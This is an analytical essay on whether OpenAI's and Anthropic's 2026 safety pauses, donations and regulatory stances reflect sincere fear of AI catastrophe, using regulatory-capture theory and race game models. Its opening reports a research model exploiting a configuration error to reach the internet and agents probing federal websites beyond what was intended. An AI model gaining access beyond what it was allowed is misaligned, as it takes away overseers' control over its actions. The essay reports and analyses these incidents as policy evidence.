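In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps that appear to have put them at some disadvantage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traced the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was OpenAI's second pause in three months, and the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites.

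That context makes the pause a poor test of belief. A company that thought extinction was a fantasy would still want to stop and fix a fault like this, if only to avoid lawsuits and lost customers. The pause may also have cost OpenAI less money than it appeared to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Eleven days without frontier training could have freed some computing power for paying customers, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

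OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a product that is nearly ready to sell probably costs more than a short break in training. But the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, when a reputation for caution was especially valuable.

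Anthropic's delay is more interesting because, according to Amodei, no incident forced it. The company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

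Anthropic's delay in training its latest model bought the world little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, and his estimate is of the safety benefit, not of lost sales. But if research barely slows down, Anthropic's position in the race probably doesn't suffer much either. Investors evidently didn't panic, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although the report gives no cause for the rise and one day's trading proves little.

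Under its internal speed limit, Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help with research on its successors. Lifland estimates that keeping to this limit all the way to highly advanced AI would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the 14-day wait's delay to superintelligence at 37 days. Both estimates use the same forecasting model, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it could end it whenever the delay became inconvenient.

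Moving staff is probably the most convincing of Anthropic's measures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that dozens of technical employees had already left capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. Such employees are among an AI company's scarcest resources, and more than 100 of them would know if the transfer hadn't happened.

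The delay itself is harder to check. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Both points seem right, because employees would notice if pretraining had secretly continued but might not know what the schedule would have been without the delay.

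An outside evaluator could check a company's claim that it has delayed or stopped work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The review came out on November 5, more than three weeks before Amodei announced the delay, so it can't confirm that the delay happened. For now the public has only the companies' word for what they stopped and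 for how long.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice. Together, the delay, the wait and the transfers should do more than another essay would to convince an observer that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. OpenAI's pause should count as weaker evidence of sincerity, because the company had an urgent practical reason to stop.

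### Political money

Donations to US political committees that must report their donors are much easier to verify than a pause. Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave about $25 million of it. The committee says it wants a single national framework for AI, and it campaigns against candidates who support strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

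Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums date from early in a campaign that ran until November, so they understate what each side eventually had to spend. Brockman gave as an individual, and much of Leading the Future's other money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the totals don't show OpenAI outspending Anthropic six to one. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen has long dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

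The donations are better evidence of what the donors want from the law than of what they believe about the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe could still pay to defeat state laws they think would do nothing to prevent it. A company that does not believe its own warnings could pay for safety rules because they would burden its rivals. Twenty million dollars is also a small sum for Anthropic, which raised four thousand times as much when it went public in November.

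Brockman's donation is still hard to reconcile with what he now says. He helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of a disclosure law, which is the lightest kind of rule. About a year later, he and Altman published their case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes. He may have changed his mind in between, in which case his next donations should go to different candidates, and the public will be able to check whether they do.

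## Rules that burden rivals more than their author

A company can profit from a rule it must obey itself if the rule costs its competitors more. Some critics think this is why AI developers ask for regulation. The rule's cost in the support condition then becomes a gain, so the company would back the rule even if it expected no safety benefit.

### How regulation can help the regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that established firms gain more from limits on new entrants than from subsidies, which new firms would enter the industry to share. His example was US oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although half that amount in cash would have been worth as much to refiners. He also noted that the Civil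 Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

People now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. ProMarket's retrospective lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, that even rules that improve safety on balance can reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can handle the cost of proving that a drug works better than small ones can, and many smaller banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

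Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a large firm gains from a measure that makes production dearer for everyone. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing. The large firm is sure to gain if, at its existing output, the market price rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise is:

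rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

Here *s* is the large firm's market share, *e* measures how much customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and *f* measures how much rivals' output responds to the price. If *s* is 0.5, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2, the price rises by half the increase in rivals' costs. A standard that adds $10 to the cost of each unit rivals sell would raise the price by $5, so the large firm would profit if its own average cost rose by less than $5.

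This formula deals with costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that most of the early theory did too. Much AI regulation instead imposes fixed costs. Auditing a model, for example, costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost doesn't make rivals charge more for each sale, so it helps a large developer mainly by driving smaller ones out of the market or discouraging them from entering it.

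A company rarely wins such a rule by openly asking for protection. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the laws remove their competition. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. The Baptists may be right about the harm, and the two groups don't have to conspire. A company that fears catastrophe could be both, so evidence that it would profit from a rule doesn't prove it is insincere.

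### A fixed cost and two sizes of developer

Suppose a rule requires audits and reports that cost every developer $50 million a year. A large developer with $65 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.08% of it on compliance. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg story that Anthropic had reached that revenue rate by August 2026. Ten small rivals with revenue of $100 million each would have to spend half of it, so they would close. If the large developer picked up 30% of their business, or $300 million, and kept a fifth of that as profit, it would gain $60 million, which is $10 million more than the rule cost it.

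Small changes to the rule reverse the result:

| Rule | Cost to the large developer | Cost to each small developer | Effect on the large developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for everyone | $50 million | $50 million | Gains $10 million |
| Audits for everyone, which the large developer already carries out | Nothing extra | $50 million | Gains $60 million |
| Audits only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | $50 million | Nothing | Loses $50 million |
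| A delay that costs everyone 2% of revenue | $1.3 billion | $2 million | Loses $1.3 billion |

A large developer that cared only about profit would support the first two rules and oppose the others. This could explain why companies have supported some rules and opposed others. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports a former congressional staffer's view that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to do the same. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, two years before it endorsed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish one. The lawsuits that SB 1047 would have allowed could have cost a large company far more than paperwork, which would explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it.

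### Sacks's charge and the thresholds in the bills

When Sacks called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture, he was less concerned about other frontier developers than about the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the plan wouldn't work for these models at all. He also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. That is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had said that the same threshold in the Anthropic draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

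Amodei had answered an earlier accusation of this kind in an August post on X, writing that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and added that the government tests Anthropic favours would be stricter for frontier models than for others. Anthropic's preferred limits on pace would hold back only the very best models while others caught up.

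SB 53 exempts developers with lower revenue from some of its requirements. A committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, according to a California Assembly analysis of July 2025. Legislators had raised it to $500 million by September, according to a later Assembly analysis. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said that Anthropic had supported the revenue exemption and proposed an early version of it. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold. Amodei exaggerates when he says that the law exempts smaller companies completely, because a smaller developer whose model exceeds the law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations still has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

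The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is much lower, but no ordinary startup would meet its $1 billion spending test. Sacks's charge therefore fails against SB 53 and is weak against the FRONTIER Act. It is stronger against a threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a revenue test, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed compute threshold covers smaller companies every year.

Exempting small firms also doesn't help medium-sized ones. In the example above, a developer with $600 million in revenue would pay 8% of it for the audits, about a hundred times the large developer's share. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that critics of SB 53 worry about this kind of regulatory cliff because companies might limit their growth to stay below the thresholds. The companies just above the thresholds are likely to include the challengers that an established developer has most reason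 to fear.

Amodei's other defence is that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. Stigler's article suggests that this answers only part of the concern. He wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine, which competes with butter, and encourage bread, which is eaten with it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would want to encourage startups that build products on Claude and suppress those that sell cheap specialised models of their own, which are the companies Sacks says he is worried about.

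Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, so a pace limit that held back every frontier developer equally could preserve its lead. A limit that held back only the most advanced models, as Amodei proposes, would instead help its challengers.

These rules may be worth having even if they burden rivals more than their author. Kahn concedes that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and modify. If some of the danger comes from small developers, a rule that burdens them may be working as intended.

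### What policy experts feared in 2024

Early research on capture in AI policy found more concern about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so a company weakening a rule could also count as capture.

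The researchers counted the interviews in which experts named each channel of influence as important:

- Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15.
- Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13.
- Influence through academia, for instance by funding research, came up in 10.
- Control of information, such as withholding details about models, came up in nine.
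- The status of industry figures and influence through the media came up in seven each.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they weren't trying to protect them, but that reason no longer holds. The other thought regulatory barriers made little difference when a training run costs billions of dollars. This objection holds up better, because a company that can't afford the computing wouldn't become a frontier rival even without regulation. Most interviewees also didn't think that industry had already captured US policy.

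Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use "AI safety" as leverage against regulatory oversight. Some of the 2024 interviewees had described one way this might work, in which a company announces a voluntary safety policy that reassures legislators and becomes the starting point for any law. Safety talk would then help the company avoid burdensome rules, whereas in Stigler's theory the company wants them.

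Neither work can show what the companies intend. The interviewees observed the companies from outside, and the counts measure how many of them were concerned about a channel, not how often or why companies use it. A company that sincerely thought its own safety policy was the best model for a law would promote it in much the same way as a company trying to avoid a stricter law.

### Predictions that failed

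Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but by his 2025 testimony he was worried about rules slowing the industry down. His 2023 request is what we would expect if large developers mainly wanted rules that smaller rivals can't afford, since they should then have welcomed licensing and compulsory audits. But that motive should also have led OpenAI to press harder for licensing as it grew, because it had more to protect and could pay the costs more easily.

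The changes to SB 53 also count against the theory. California's Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. In response, legislators dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold. An established company trying to burden its rivals would have wanted to keep the audits and lower the threshold. Trade groups represent small members as well as large ones, so the frontier developers may not have asked for these changes themselves, but there is little sign that they fought to keep the stricter version.

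One possible defence of the theory is that licensing wouldn't protect American developers very well. Stigler accepted that the state can't easily control entry in some industries. An American licence wouldn't stop Chinese companies from developing competing models, and Sacks expects China not to adopt the same constraints. Weak protection would explain why OpenAI became less supportive of licensing, but it also makes protecting profits a worse explanation for why anyone asks for it.

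Big companies' opposition to liability is evidence against the simple claim that they like regulation, but a more careful version of the theory, that they favor rules that burden their rivals more, predicts it. A small developer can't pay out more than it owns, while a large one has billions that plaintiffs could pursue. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks, who presents himself as a defender of startups, prefers product liability to an approval regime. But the more careful version can explain almost any position after the fact, unless someone estimates, before the companies choose sides, how much each would pay.

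Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind endorsed SB 53, which is evidence against the idea that companies support rules they already meet. Both had published safety frameworks of their own, so a duty to publish one should have cost them little more than it cost Anthropic. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reported that OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 warned against regulations that might drive startups out of California. Legislators had already added the exemption for startups by then, and Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage". Compliance costs alone can't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI took such different positions on a rule that both could easily meet.

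## Why a company may want a rule for all and refuse restraint alone

Competition can keep a company from acting on its fears. If it slows down alone, its rivals may take its customers while most of the danger remains. A law that slowed everyone would remove more of the danger without reducing the company's market share. A company can therefore consistently refuse to slow down alone and ask the government to slow everyone.

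### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races and the other slows down, the racer gets everything. A catastrophe would cost each company 100, and its probability is 10% if both race, 6% if one does and 2% if neither does. When both race, each expects 5 from the market minus 10% of 100, or −5. The table gives one company's expected result in each case:

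| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Company races** | −5 | 4 |
| **Company slows down** | −6 | 3 |

Each company does 1 point better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets −5. If both slowed down, each would get 3. Compared with both racing, a company would therefore gain 8 points from a rule that bound them both but lose 1 from a rule that bound it alone.

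The support condition explains the difference. A company that slows down alone lowers the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, which is worth 4 to it, but loses 5 in sales. The universal rule lowers the chance by eight points, and neither company loses sales.

Small changes in the numbers would change this result, though. If a company counted the catastrophe as a loss of more than 125 instead of 100, it would slow down whatever its rival did. It would also slow down if the slower company could keep more than a tenth of the market. So an executive who counts the full loss from human extinction can't defend racing with this game alone.

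### An unbound foreign rival

Two domestic companies may still prefer a rule when a third company operates in a country that the law can't reach. The market is still worth 10, the fastest companies divide it equally, and each company that races adds four percentage points to a basic risk of 2%. If all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 14% and each company expects about −10.7. If a domestic rule slows the first two, the foreign company takes the whole market and the chance falls to 6%. The domestic companies then expect −6 each, which is better than −10.7 even though they have lost all their customers.

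They would oppose it if the foreign company accounted for most of the danger. Each domestic company would give up a third of the market, or about 3.3, so the rule would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 3.3 percentage points. If it only lowered the chance from 14% to 12%, because the foreign company would soon build the same dangerous systems anyway, both domestic companies would be better off racing. But the domestic companies would lose no customers if the foreign company were so far behind that it would still trail after they slowed down.

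The foreign company has little reason to join the rule. It gets 4 by racing alone and only about 1.3 by slowing down with the others. It would join if it thought the alternative was a three-way race, but the domestic companies can't easily threaten that, since they would do worse in one than under their own rule.

### Race models and the conditions for cooperation

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team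 minds losing.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. It has no reason to do so if:

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, meaning the follower considers losing as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the lead is 0.5 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

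Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can raise the danger. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Their model shows how wanting slower progress can be consistent with wanting a larger American lead over China, because a team that is further ahead can be more careful. But the teams in the model have no way to agree on a limit.

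Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield took up that possibility in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- **High trust.** Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside.** Everyone does well if all cooperate (the 3 in the two-company game).
- **Low exposure.** A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't (the −6).
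- **Low advantage.** A company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation (the 4).
- **Shared downside.** Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates (the −5).

Trust makes no difference in the original game, because racing is better even against a rival that will certainly slow down. But if customers or courts punished a company for racing alone, reducing its payoff from 4 to 2, it would do better to slow down whenever it thought its rival more than 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind were also less bad, at −5.5 instead of −6, that threshold would fall to one in three. A binding rule is supposed to make trust unnecessary by imposing a penalty of more than 1 for racing, whatever the rival does.

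Companies also face this choice more than once. If the two-company game recurred every year and each company responded to racing by racing too, a company that broke a slowdown would gain 1 in the first year and lose 8 in every later year. A voluntary slowdown could therefore last without any law if the companies could observe each other. It would break down if a single year's lead were enough to win permanently, which many people in the industry fear would be the case with AI that can improve itself.

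### The requests and agreements of 2026

Employees of several leading developers described the problem in much the same terms in July 2026. They signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The main proposals and events of the following months differ a good deal in whom they cover and how firmly:

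| Measure | Whom it covers | What it involves | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first step, September 12 | Anthropic, and other frontier developers if governments require it | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| Amodei's second step | Frontier developers in democratic countries | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | A proposal, parts of which need government support |
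| Amodei's third step | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordination as far as they can verify compliance | A proposal |
| Antitrust suit, September 18 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A claim that they may not agree with each other to slow down | An allegation, on which no court has ruled |
| White House accord, September 29 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside audits and board committees | Voluntary |
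| Altman and Brockman's memo, November 30 | Every frontier developer | Shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes | A proposal |

Amodei's plan follows the logic of the game. Anthropic takes the first step alone, but the steps that would slow it down depend on other companies or governments. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, which doesn't require halting training.

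The first step is meant to let outsiders verify a later slowdown, but it doesn't slow anyone down itself. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. It is a sensible place to start, because companies that can't observe each other can't keep a bargain. But it is also the least burdensome of the three steps, so an insincere company might well have chosen it too.

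By November Anthropic had gone a little further alone, but its 14-day wait between models is only about a fifth as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. The game predicts that the voluntary wait would be shorter, though we can't infer from it whether 14 days was the longest Anthropic could manage.

OpenAI makes the competitive argument too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman say the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind, and that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the memo doesn't specify where that threshold is, who would check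 compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. In terms of the game, the memo describes the outcome in which both companies get 3, but not the penalty that would keep them there.

Altman and Brockman also say that competition drives progress and helps prevent power from concentrating. They want companies to keep competing up to a shared limit, which requires a way to measure how close each company is to it.

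They propose perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested it the week before. He expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of the score reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to commit to limits that they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a reply on LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that different companies' scores aren't comparable. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. A limit on the raw score would therefore stop Anthropic first. Measuring prediction per character on the same texts would fix most of this, but the example shows how a rule written for every company can restrict one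 much sooner than another.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores to get the idea started. He admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right, such openness raises the danger while the race continues, so it is worth the risk only if a limit follows.

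The White House accord contains no such limit. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that its signatories promised to set up robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. But according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, no one announced any means of enforcing it, and Trump still opposed legislation.

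Trump also told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It is hard to see how, since the auditors' reports go to each company's own board. Rivals would learn little from them, so the accord does little to build trust. It also doesn't change what a company gains by racing, unless the embarrassment of breaking a promise to the president outweighed that gain. The accord's main advantage is its breadth, since it includes Meta, which had never asked for a slowdown. Zuckerberg called it a start.

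### The antitrust suit

Rivals that agree to restrain their output risk breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Amodei anticipated this problem in September and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Siddiqui reported that, shortly before Amodei's essay came out, Altman had raised at a staff meeting the idea of pausing in coordination with rival laboratories.

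Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on September 18 on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, and that this agreement will make subscriptions worth less. Public endorsements of an essay seem like weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when nobody had said how much any company would slow down.

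The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to several companies asking Congress for regulation. Huamani reported that they object to the companies' "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. If the plaintiffs are right, a company may legally restrain itself alone and lose money, but companies may not make the private agreement that would solve this problem, so only a public rule is left. Antitrust law is therefore a fair excuse for not making a private pact but not for opposing legislation, because US courts have long protected companies that lobby together for a law.

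Even without the suit, a private pact would be hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree. A company that endorses a limit for everybody gives up nothing until somebody imposes the limit. Four days after Amodei's essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that nobody had named a model that would be delayed because of it. That complaint was fair in September, though Anthropic has since delayed a model.

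### Laws that already cover every competitor

A company that resists restraint only because its rivals would overtake it should welcome a law that covers those rivals. Many of the laws that AI companies fought did cover them. SB 1047 would have applied to companies that developed the largest models and did business in California, wherever they had their headquarters. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Under either law, OpenAI, Google, Meta and any Chinese company selling in that market would have to follow the same rules, so the fear of being overtaken by the others gives none of them a reason to object.

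Anthropic's lukewarm support for SB 1047 is open to the same criticism, because the bill would have bound its main rivals as well.

The companies have a partial answer. Laws like these apply to a developer because it sells in a market, so it can avoid them by leaving. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe. A state law also has less control over models that people download from abroad. If California alone required a long delay before release, a company that stayed out of the state could pull ahead everywhere else. The game is therefore a reasonable defence for opposing a state limit on pace, but a poor one for opposing a state disclosure law, because publishing a safety plan doesn't let a rival overtake anyone and no frontier developer would abandon California to avoid it.

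Fear of being undercut by competitors doesn't explain OpenAI's preference for federal rules very well. A federal law would cover almost the same competitors as a California law, since they all sell in California. The company may have other good reasons to want one set of rules instead of fifty, such as lower legal costs.

### The China argument

The foreign rival in most of these debates is China. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that America "must win the AI race with China", and praised the Trump administration for recognising this. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in the Cairo Review, many American policymakers believe that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence wins, because they can use it for strategic gain. If they are right, even a small delay could be disastrous.

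This argument can defeat any rule, because every rule has drawbacks and China will always be outside American law. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders argued even more broadly that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. Such arguments are useful only with estimates of how far ahead the American companies are, how long the rule would delay them, and how much danger it would remove. In the three-company game, the domestic companies accepted the loss of their entire market when the rule reduced risk by eight percentage points, but refused it when the reduction was two points.

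In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) breaks the China argument into three assumptions and rejects all of them. He calls the policy that the argument supports the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to win.

The first assumption is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that deregulates gives up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts months. But the small gap also weakens his argument, because even a short delay could lose so narrow a lead, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a narrow lead makes a race dangerous. His point is stronger if no lead is decisive, because then losing one for a few months matters less.

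The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri answers that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he cites environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. Its findings may apply to audits and disclosure, but they can't apply to a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, whose purpose is to slow companies down.

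The last assumption is that moving faster makes a country safer on balance. Abiri thinks deregulation makes it less safe, first through disinformation and cyberattacks, later by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually by encouraging both countries to deploy systems they can't control. This is his most persuasive reply, because an American model that escapes control is dangerous to Americans whether or not China has one too. But it doesn't settle the matter for someone who thinks a Chinese lead would itself be a catastrophe.

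Another reply is to hold the rival back instead of speeding up. In Senate testimony for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A country that restricts those exports successfully can slow its own companies down without losing its lead, as in the version of the game where the foreign company trails anyway. Chhabra also said that Anthropic had become the only frontier developer to refuse service to companies majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever they operate. So Anthropic is willing to act alone in turning away customers when it thinks this serves national security, even though its rivals can take them.

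The China argument is strongest against limits on pace and weakest against disclosure rules, but OpenAI has used it in roughly the opposite way. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, which Abiri quotes, the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws, most of which would hardly have slowed it down. Twenty months later, OpenAI was asking for limits on the capability of its most advanced systems, even though American law still did not bind China. OpenAI may have come to see AI itself as the greater danger after its own agents misbehaved. If so, the China argument was never a reason to reject rules in general, and the company should now say which of the laws it opposed on those grounds it would accept.

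## Disagreement over which rules would reduce the risk

An executive who fears catastrophe can still reject a safety bill because they think it regulates the wrong stage. A dangerous model could do harm during training, while employees use it inside the company, or after customers gain access. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm in the first two stages. Someone who expects the first disaster to begin inside an AI company can therefore oppose a bill on pre-release tests and support one that covers internal use.

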